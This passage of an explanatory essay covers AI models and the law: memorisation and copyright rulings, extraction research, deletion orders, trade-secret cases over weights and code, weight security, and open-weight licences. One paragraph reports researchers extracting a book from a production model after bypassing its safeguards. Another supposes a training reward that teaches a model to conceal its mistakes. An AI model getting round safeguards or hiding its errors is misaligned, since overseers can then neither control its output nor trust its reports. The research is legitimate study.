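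Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* predicts that the repeated prompts will be a focus of any appeal. They barely weaken the finding of memorisation, because a model would be very unlikely to produce the chorus of "Mambo No. 5" by chance in 176 attempts, but they suggest that ordinary users would seldom get the song. The court accepted that people who may need 176 attempts cannot call up a work whenever they choose, and it rejected one of GEMA's claims for that reason.

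The court also ruled against Suno on a broader point, holding that a company infringes merely by offering a model that has memorised works and reproduces them in response to open-ended prompts, even if no user ever retrieves them. It added that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the text and data mining exception does not cover training on protected works. If higher courts agree, developers of general models will need licences in Germany, because none of them can guarantee that a model has memorised no protected works.

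GEMA would be well placed to sell those licences. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it asked Suno to take one before suing and got no answer, and it wants fees for training, outputs and what users do with the outputs. GEMA also represents many songwriters at once, which avoids the difficulty Meta had when it tried to license books whose rights were scattered among individual authors.

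The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for all member states, but its first generative AI case will probably leave it open. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over chatbot answers that drew on its news sites. Its example was a Gemini summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the claim rests on a press publishers' right separate from copyright, and the summary described a 25-metre pool that the article did not mention.

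On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the judges his non-binding advice. He advised them not to answer the questions about training. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considered those questions hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also gave his view that the text and data mining exception generally permits training. That is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's broadest statement, though he warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. The judges are still deliberating, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. If they take his advice, the German appeal courts will have to deal with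 memorisation without guidance from this case.

### How researchers measure memorisation

Training spreads what a model learns across billions of numbers, called weights, so nobody can look up a text in them. Researchers instead test whether the model will produce the text. They commonly give it 50 tokens from a book and check whether it continues with the next 50.

One attempt to make a model reproduce a passage proves little, since models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. With an open-weight model, researchers can read those probabilities and multiply them to get the chance of reproducing the whole passage. If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a 99 per cent chance, it will produce all of it about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 90 per cent per token, it will do so about 0.5 per cent of the time, which is still far more often than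 it would produce an arbitrary passage it had not memorised.

In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this method to overlapping passages from books in Books3, the pirated collection that Meta had named in its first Llama paper. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised 42 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* novel well enough to reproduce a 50-token passage at least half the time. The figure was 4.4 per cent for the largest of Meta's first Llama models, released in February 2023.

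The researchers then tried to extract the whole book. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), by two of the researchers, describes the result. Given a short snippet from the opening, Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the 304-page novel. The text matched the original by 99.2 per cent, and most of the differences were formatting or American spelling. Given only the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the model generated hundreds of pages of that book. Meta had also trained on *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the authors' suit against the company. But when the researchers tried that book, the model made up a different story about the same hero.

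Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data, which probably explains why they memorise so much more of a famous novel than of a lesser-known one. Estimates of how much training text models memorise range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, and depend heavily on the model, the texts and the method. Failing to extract a text doesn't prove that it is absent from the model, because another prompt might produce it. Newer methods have found near-verbatim copies that older ones missed.

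Outsiders can't see a closed model's token probabilities, and its owner can filter its answers, but they can sometimes still extract text it was trained on. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, extracted 95.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they got 4 per cent before the model refused to continue.

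### When the weights contain a copy

US courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorised. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. A hard drive holding Llama 3.1 70B easily fits that definition for *Harry Potter*. A model that produces a paragraph of a novel once in every thousand attempts is a much less clear case.

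Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a practical approach and find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. They think this is the most likely reading of current law but unsatisfying as policy. Under that test, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would be a copy of *Harry Potter* but not, on present evidence, of *Sandman Slim*. Lemley has represented the defendants in lawsuits against Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI, but the test he and Cooper predict does not especially favor Meta.

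Some critics think even this goes too far. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the Munich court in the OpenAI case treated the possibility of reconstructing a work as a copy, even though the model contained no physical copy. This objection is weak for heavily memorised books, because a compressed file doesn't look like a novel either until a program decodes it, and with the right settings Llama produces the same text every time. It is stronger for works that a model reproduces only after many attempts. The Suno songs might fail Lemley and Cooper's test for that reason, although the Munich court had no doubt that the model contained them.

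The word "straightforward" also makes the answer depend on which extraction methods are available. If someone later publishes a better one, a model that was lawful at release could become an infringing copy even though its weights have not changed. A developer can test for memorisation before release, but only with the methods available then.

### What this means for open-weight models

If weights contain a copy of a book, a company that downloads them to its server makes another copy of the book. Lemley and Cooper point out that this would be direct infringement even if the model never produced any of the text, unless fair use excused it. The developer that publishes the file, the sites that host it and the users who download it could all be liable. The UK rule on importing infringing copies is milder because it applies only to people who know or have reason to believe that the copy infringes.

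For users, an injunction would usually be a bigger threat than damages. American statutory damages apply per work, not per download, so a start-up whose downloaded model contains ten registered books would usually owe at least $7,500. But the owner of one memorised novel could ask a court to stop Meta from distributing a model trained on trillions of words, and could demand a high price for dropping the request. This is the holdout problem again, with hundreds of thousands of potential holdouts. American law offers some protection against it. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* in 2006, courts have not granted injunctions automatically and can award damages instead.

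Fine-tuned versions would often infringe too, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and may not remove a memorised book. A model distilled from Llama's answers to mathematics problems would probably not infringe, because its training data would not include the book.

Closed models are less exposed to copyright claims. Their owners can filter outputs, keep the weights in a country with more favourable law and settle with anyone who complains. An open-weight developer can do none of this after release, because users run the file themselves and can remove any filter. Copyright law could therefore push developers towards keeping their models closed, which would somewhat slow proliferation.

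However, it would do so regardless of how dangerous a model is, because the legal risk depends on which texts the model has memorised and not on what it can do. The restraint might also be short-lived. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2022) found that removing duplicate passages before training made models emit memorised text about a tenth as often. A developer who lost in court could clean the data, train again and release an equally capable model.

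### Orders to delete a model

Someone whose work or personal data is inside a model may want the model destroyed, and in some cases the law allows it. Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies. It also covers moulds, masters and other articles used to reproduce them, so a claimant could argue that a model should be destroyed even if it is only a means of making copies. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles. But section 503 leaves that decision to the court, and a judge would probably hesitate to destroy a model that cost $1.5 billion to train when damages could compensate the owners of the memorised works.

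The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and privacy rules, has already obtained orders requiring companies to delete models. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement because it takes away what a company gained from data it should not have used.

| Company | Conduct the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users of its photo app about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, face data it held without consent, and models developed with users' photos |
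| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and Kurbo (2022) | Collected data from children under 13 through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images and any algorithms developed from them |

The Everalbum order had the most direct effect on an AI developer. The company had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to build face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. The order required it to delete that technology as well as the photos. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a newer model trained without its users' photos, so the order did not put it out of business. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had bought its face recognition from outside suppliers, so its order required it to tell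 third parties to delete the images and anything they had built from them.

All three companies agreed to these terms in settlements, and no court has decided whether the FTC could impose them on a company that refused. The models were also small and specialised, so deleting one was a manageable loss. A company told to delete its main language model would have strong reason to contest the order.

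Compliance is hard to check. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and the FTC can demand records and seek fines if a company breaks an order. This gives managers a strong reason to obey, but it does not prove that every copy is gone. Technical tests can help a little. If a later model reproduces text that should have been only in the deleted model's training data, it was probably derived from that model. An inspector could also compare the two models' weights, since a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of the original, but this would require keeping a copy of the deleted model, or at least detailed measurements of it.

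European privacy regulators can go further than the FTC's settlements. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out how data protection law applies to trained models in Opinion 28/2024, at the request of the Irish regulator. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data, from the weights or by asking the model questions, is insignificant. A model is not automatically anonymous because it consists only of numbers. The Board's test resembles the one for memorisation in copyright, but it is stricter on developers than Lemley and Cooper's because data that is difficult to extract can still count.

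A regulator can fine a developer that unlawfully trained a model on personal data, restrict its use of the model or order it to erase the data. If those measures are not enough, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate. A developer can avoid most of these measures by making the model truly anonymous before using it, because the board said that the earlier breach should not then affect the model's later operation.

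The opinion also covers companies that use a model made by someone else. If the model still contains personal data, they must make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it lawfully. This duty also applies to businesses that download open-weight models. The privacy officer at a Frankfurt bank will take it seriously, but a hobbyist or a criminal group probably won't.

Deletion worked in the FTC cases because one company, or a company and its known suppliers, held every copy. It can't work the same way for a model like Llama 3.1 70B. If Meta erased its own file, copies would remain on the machines of other people, who were not parties to the case and are mostly unknown. In August 2024 Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, removed its page for version 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but other users already had the file and uploaded it again.

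## Weights as trade secrets: the xAI and Google cases

Developers of closed models try to prevent the first leak because they cannot recall a model once strangers have copies. Their main legal tool against an employee or rival who takes one is trade secret law. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that competition for engineers and the weakness of other intellectual property rights have pushed AI companies towards trade secret lawsuits. The main American cases concern source code, chip designs and product plans, not stolen weights, but a court would apply the same statute to weights.

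### Why hiring xAI's engineers was not enough

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleged that eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. It accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of copying its source code around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. In August it sued Li, and in September it sued OpenAI.

Much of xAI's case rested on timing. The employees had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had downloaded xAI files while negotiating their new jobs. The recruiter sent Li a link to what xAI believed was a cloud storage location, and xAI alleged that Li uploaded its code to a personal cloud account the next day. OpenAI answered in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and that xAI never claimed Li had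 uploaded the code to the linked location. xAI itself alleged that Fraiture had deleted his copy before he started at OpenAI. It alleged little more about the other employees than that they had had access to secrets and now worked for a competitor.

Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a case, so Lin did not decide whether anyone had stolen anything. Tishler (2026) explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that Lin objected because xAI had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI but not what OpenAI did.

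The federal statute covers acquiring, disclosing or using a stolen secret, but xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received the code or built any of it into its systems. A company can also be liable for encouraging a theft, but xAI did not allege that OpenAI had made either job offer conditional on bringing files. An employer can be responsible for what its staff do with stolen files at work, but Fraiture, by xAI's own account, no longer had the files, and Li never worked at OpenAI.

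xAI had itself kept Li out of OpenAI. In its separate suit against him it won a temporary order barring him from any role there until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its files, and OpenAI then withdrew its offer. The order protected xAI's code but, as Tishler points out, it also removed any basis for arguing that OpenAI had used the code through him.

Some American states would have let xAI argue that an engineer in a similar new job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California rejects this doctrine, known as inevitable disclosure. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeals court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment contract into a ban on working for competitors, which California does not enforce.

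xAI asked for six more months to investigate. Lin refused, replying that it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The complaint that xAI filed in March concentrated on Li's recruitment, including the questions OpenAI had asked him about his past projects. On 15 June Lin dismissed that version too, this time without leave to amend. She wrote that xAI's theory could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Nor had xAI shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

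The ruling protects ordinary hiring, but it is hard on real victims of theft, because the best evidence of use is in the rival's own records, and a plaintiff usually gets to see those only after its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. Tishler's follow-up article, Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, looks for ways around this. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang*, a 2019 case about self-driving cars, the defendant's company demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time, and the judge granted an injunction without a direct comparison of the code. The same argument is harder to make about language models, because every large lab releases better ones every few months.

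Tishler also argues that use of a trade secret is hard to prove because even developers don't understand how their models work. This matters less than it seems because a court has to decide whether OpenAI's engineers used a file. The change history of their code could show that, even if nobody can explain what the resulting model does. Stolen weights would be easier to trace, even after fine-tuning. An idea in an engineer's head, such as which mixture of training data works best, is the hardest to trace.

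### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple has got further against OpenAI in a dispute about hardware. In July 2026 it sued the company, its hardware chief and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who had left Apple that January after eight years. Apple accuses them of extracting confidential information about its product designs, components, testing and suppliers for use in developing OpenAI's planned consumer devices. Apple later said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

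OpenAI denies having or wanting Apple's secrets and says Apple is treating normal job interviews as theft. It made a similar argument against xAI. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is legal in California, but that OpenAI has a problem if those employees took documents and OpenAI is using them.

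At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less willing to let Apple inspect every device and file store that might hold its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". According to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI accused a former employee who had returned to Apple of sending more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. Apple says it found no evidence of this.

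In late October the court ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruitment and its employees' devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet on the injunction or on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case. Apple has obtained access to OpenAI's internal records, which xAI never did.

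### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors brought a case against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied confidential documents to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, two weeks before he resigned, according to Information Age's *Google engineer guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the systems built around them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a large model.

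Estimates of how much material Ding took vary. After the trial, the Justice Department put it at more than 2,000 pages, while The Wire China reported an earlier allegation of 105 trade secrets in over 1,200 documents, totalling more than 14,000 pages. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft, and later added three more theft counts and seven counts of economic espionage. Trade secret theft requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, while economic espionage requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it. Ding had started an AI company in China while still employed by Google. He had also applied to a Shanghai government talent programme, promising to help China build computing infrastructure of international standard.

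A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026 after an 11-day trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge was Vince Chhabria, who also heard the authors' case against Meta. Ding faces up to 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage. The maximums add up to 175 years, but American judges rarely impose consecutive sentences for related counts. The court does not seem to have announced a sentence yet.

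Ding's prosecutors had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard than xAI had to meet to avoid dismissal. But they did not have to show that a rival company had used the documents. They had Google's records of the copying, and they could search Ding's home and accounts, which a private plaintiff can't do. Trade secret law is therefore much stronger against the person who takes a file than against that person's next employer.

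The conviction came almost three years after most of the copying and could not undo any disclosure. It also depended on catching Ding in California. The FBI searched his home shortly before a one-way flight to Beijing that he had booked for early January 2024. If he had reached China with model weights, the United States could have charged him but probably never tried him.

### The Beijing ruling on Douyin's model

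A Chinese court has gone further than any American court in protecting model weights themselves. Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, developed a model that turns photographs into comic-style pictures. Yiruike, the Beijing company behind the camera app B612, built that model's structure and parameters (weights) into its own product, according to MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025).

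On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court rejected Yiruike's appeal and held that a model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests" under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law (quoted in China Law & Practice, *In the News*, 2025). The court relied on Article 2, the statute's general rule on honest commercial conduct, and did not accept that copyright protected the model (National Law Review, *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, 2025).

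Article 2 does not require the owner to have kept anything secret. That could matter a great deal for a model that runs on customers' phones, because a skilled engineer can extract the file, and perhaps for a leaked model that is no longer secret. In the earlier example of Alder's leaked weights, Birch could argue in an American court that the trade secret no longer existed. Under the Beijing court's approach, Alder could answer that a competitor had still taken the product of its investment.

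The protection is also narrower because it covers only unfair conduct by businesses, so it would help Douyin against another app maker but not against a hobbyist or a spy. Chinese courts do not have to follow one another's rulings the way American lower courts follow appeals courts, though Mondaq's *The Evolving China's Judicial Practice in Anti-Unfair Competition* lists a dispute with matching facts among eight typical cases.

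### How much security courts require

American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a developer that leaves its weights on an open server may lose its right to sue. This gives AI companies a reason to secure their weights. Ghiam and Pauling (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Protecting AI Models with Trade Secrets*, advise companies to encrypt files, require multi-factor authentication and give access only to people whose jobs need it. They also recommend confidentiality agreements, monitoring, regular audits and a procedure for making departing employees return or destroy any confidential material they hold.

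This list is sensible for most businesses, but it falls well short of what might keep a dangerous model from a foreign intelligence service. In its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of protection, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| RAND security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate budget of the attack |
|---|---|---|
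| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Ghiam and Pauling's advice would bring a company roughly to level 2, with some of the insider controls needed for level 3. Courts can require stronger protection for more valuable secrets, but they do not require perfection. Ding's case shows how far from perfect reasonable measures can be. The jury could convict him of theft only if Google had taken such measures, yet he had copied confidential documents for about eleven months. According to the indictment, he avoided detection by pasting the material into the Notes app on his work laptop and converting it to PDF files.

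Courts have deliberately not required trade secret owners to buy expensive security. In *DuPont v. Christopher* in 1970, photographers flew over a DuPont chemical plant under construction in Texas, where the company's secret process was visible from the air. The Fifth Circuit ruled for DuPont, reasoning that it should not have to pay for a roof over an unfinished factory to defeat such a trick. Because companies can sue when someone exploits a gap in their security, they don't have to guard against every possible theft. This works well if only the owner is harmed and the thief can pay damages.

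With a dangerous model, neither may be true. To use invented figures, suppose a lab could spend $100 million on security that would cut the chance of theft from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and that a theft would cost the lab $1.5 billion. The lab's expected saving is $60 million, so it would not spend the money. If it expected to recover half its loss by suing the thief, the saving would fall to $30 million. But if the theft would also cause $10 billion of harm to the public, the expected saving for the lab and the public together is $460 million, far more than the security costs. A lab that thought a theft would ruin it would spend more, but the gap between its own loss and the public's would remain, and trade secret law does nothing to close it.

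Some labs have promised more than a court would probably require. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had designed its protections to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who target the company specifically. That goal corresponds to about level 3 on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Neither standard comes from trade secret law, and the companies can revise them.

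### Secrecy, safety research and staff moves

Trade secret protection also covers training methods, which gives developers a reason not to disclose them. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. The safety reason has some merit, since publishing such details helps careless developers as well as careful ones. But outsiders who want to know why a model behaves badly often need the same details.

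If a lab discovers that one of its training rewards teaches a model to conceal mistakes, a full explanation would describe the reward, which rivals could then copy. But if the lab publishes only the finding, other researchers can't reproduce it or check whether their own models have the same fault. Labs have less reason to withhold papers on how models deceive their users, which reveal little about how to build them, and they still publish many of these. They have more reason to withhold a method that makes a model both safer and more capable, although rivals' customers would benefit from it too.

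Employees who see a danger have limited legal protection. The federal statute lets them disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect them if they send the information to an outside researcher, or if the danger involves no suspected violation.

Much of what labs do not publish spreads when people change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, joined Anthropic in 2024. California law lets departing employees use their general skill and experience at a new employer, including what they know about testing models, which safeguards fail, and how to make models more powerful.

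An engineer who moves to a new employer poses a much smaller proliferation risk than the theft of weights. Even one who knows how to train a frontier model needs an employer with a billion dollars' worth of computing, and few have that much, though some of those are backed by a state. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough hardware to run them. California's rule lets people change employers but not take files, so it suits safety fairly well.

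In practice, employees are less free to move between companies than Lin's rulings suggest. OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer after a temporary order, long before any court could decide whether he had given OpenAI anything. Few companies will withdraw an offer without evidence of copied files, but a safety researcher with an offer from a rival lab may still turn it down rather than risk a lawsuit.

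## Open licences: Meta's Llama and the models that followed

A developer that publishes its weights gives up trade secret protection for them, since anyone can download the file. If it still wants a say in how the model is used and by whom, it needs a licence. Meta has tried to control its models this way for longer than any other large company. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, for noncommercial work. About a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) reports that Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted copies, but gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

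In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to everyone, businesses included, under a licence with conditions. Later versions of Llama kept most of them.

### The Llama licence, clause by clause

Users accept Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, dated April 2025, by clicking a button or by using the model. The agreement lets them run, copy, change and share the model free of charge under whatever rights Meta owns in it, which leaves open whether Meta owns any.

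The best-known condition affects only Meta's largest rivals. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release must ask for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse at its sole discretion. Because Meta can refuse, this is a property rule in Calabresi and Melamed's terms. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals and discussed TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as one of them. The test applies once per version, so a company that passes 700 million users later keeps its rights to the version it already has. Everyone below the limit can build a business on Llama without paying Meta.

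Anyone who shares the model, or a product that contains it, must include a copy of the licence and a copyright notice, and display the words "Built with Llama". If they use Llama or its outputs to make and distribute another model, that model's name must begin with "Llama". Llama 2's licence banned using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta replaced that ban with the naming requirement in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1.

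The licence also incorporates an acceptable use policy, which prohibits using the model for weapons, military purposes, spam, fake reviews or impersonating people without their consent. The policy requires developers to tell their users about known dangers of their systems. Meta used it to withhold Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the EU. According to Meta, fine-tuned versions must comply with both the licence and the policy.

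If a user breaks any of these terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. The licence ends automatically if a user sues Meta or another company on the grounds that Llama or its outputs infringe the user's intellectual property. A publisher that builds its archive search on Llama therefore can't sue over Llama's training data without losing its right to use the model.

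Tan, Vincent and colleagues note in *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2026) that open-source developers have widely criticised these restrictions and Meta's power to revoke the licence. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not accept licences that exclude particular fields of use.

In 2022, before Meta released Llama, the developers of the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted "responsible AI licences". These let anyone use a model except for listed purposes, which for Stable Diffusion included giving medical advice. Most developers have not adopted such restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21 per cent came with an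 acceptable use policy, while 61 per cent had a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0.

### DeepSeek's MIT licence and Moonshot's conditions

The MIT licence, a short software licence from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lets people use, change and sell a work for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice and licence text. DeepSeek released its R1 model under this licence in January 2025 and stated that others could train their own models on R1's outputs. Its V3 model, released a month earlier, had come with a list of prohibited uses, which DeepSeek dropped for R1.

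A developer can't easily use a separate policy to restrict what its licence permits unconditionally. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but it releases most of them under Apache 2.0 and does not mention the policy in the licence or the model descriptions. Chae and colleagues point out that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without requiring anyone to accept further terms, which leaves little legal room for restrictions published elsewhere.

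Moonshot released Kimi K2 and K2.5 under a modified MIT licence. If a commercial product uses either model or a derivative and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, the company offering it must prominently display the model's name in the product.

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, became the first prominent test of this clause. In March 2026 it announced a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning Moonshot. Within a day a user found an internal model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5", and Moonshot employees publicly questioned whether Cursor had followed the licence. Cursor's reported revenue of about $2 billion a year was roughly eight times the threshold.

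Cursor confirmed that it had built its model on Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into Moonshot's base model. He also said that Cursor complied with the licence through its hosting partner, Fireworks AI. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor from its official account and called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, said it had been a mistake to leave Kimi out of the announcement.

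It is still unclear whether Cursor broke the licence, because the partnership may have had its own terms that replaced the display duty. Moonshot got public credit only because Cursor had left a recognisable name in its software. A company that renamed the model more carefully might have kept its origin hidden.

Moonshot asked for more than credit for Kimi K3, since the largest businesses that sell access to models also need a separate agreement, as the first section described. Meta now uses both permissive and restrictive licences. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model that runs on a home computer, under Apache 2.0 (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). In October it released the much larger Muse Spark Open under a new licence with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use it for free (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark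 Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). Meta did not release the weights of its more advanced Muse Wonder (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

| Model | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | MIT | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Llama 4 Community License | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users; attribution; names of derivatives begin with "Llama"; acceptable use policy |
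| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Modified MIT | Display the model's name above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot's own | Separate agreement for businesses that sell model access and take in over $20 million in twelve months |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Muse Model License | Limited commercial terms, free for many developers |

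### Whether anyone owns the weights

Open-source software licences work because copying code without permission infringes copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a hobbyist had given away model railway software on condition that users credit its authors, and a company copied it without the credits. The Federal Circuit ruled that breaking such a condition could be copyright infringement, so the hobbyist didn't need a contract with the company to enforce it.

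Meta and Moonshot can use the same method only if copyright covers weights, and no American court has decided whether it does. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think it probably doesn't.

Part of Henderson and Lemley's argument concerns authorship. The US Copyright Office considers a work protected only if a human had creative control over it and "actually formed" its expression. It compares prompting an AI model to instructing a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry out the instructions. Henderson and Lemley see training similarly. Engineers choose the data and the method, but an algorithm sets each of the billions of weights. The other part of their argument concerns function. Weights are numbers a computer uses to turn an input into an output, so a court could treat them as a method of operation, like Selden's bookkeeping system.

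The best objection to this comes from ordinary software. In *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983, the Third Circuit held that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it and it is functional. Someone who downloads Llama copies the whole file, just as Franklin copied Apple's programs. Henderson and Lemley reply that a programmer writes the original code and a compiler only translates it, but nobody writes an original version of the weights.

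That reply is convincing about authorship in most cases, but developers can still point to photography. A photographer doesn't set each pixel either, yet gets copyright for choosing the subject, angle and light. A team that spends months selecting examples to give a model a particular voice also makes creative choices. But developers choose most training data because it makes the model better at its tasks, and copyright doesn't protect choices made for that reason. The functional argument therefore seems the stronger of the two, and a developer would have to overcome both.

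Meta could also claim that the weights are a compilation of its training data. American law protects a collection only if somebody selected or arranged it creatively, which is hard to show for text that automated tools gathered from the web. The claim would also damage Meta's defence against authors, who argue that Llama stores their books. Meta probably owns copyright in the software it publishes for running its models, but users can choose other software. Meta lists seven programs that run Muse Spark Open.

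If Henderson and Lemley are right, Moonshot and Meta lose their best means of enforcing licence conditions on people who have no contract with them. DeepSeek is barely affected, because its licence imposes almost no conditions.

### What a contract can still do

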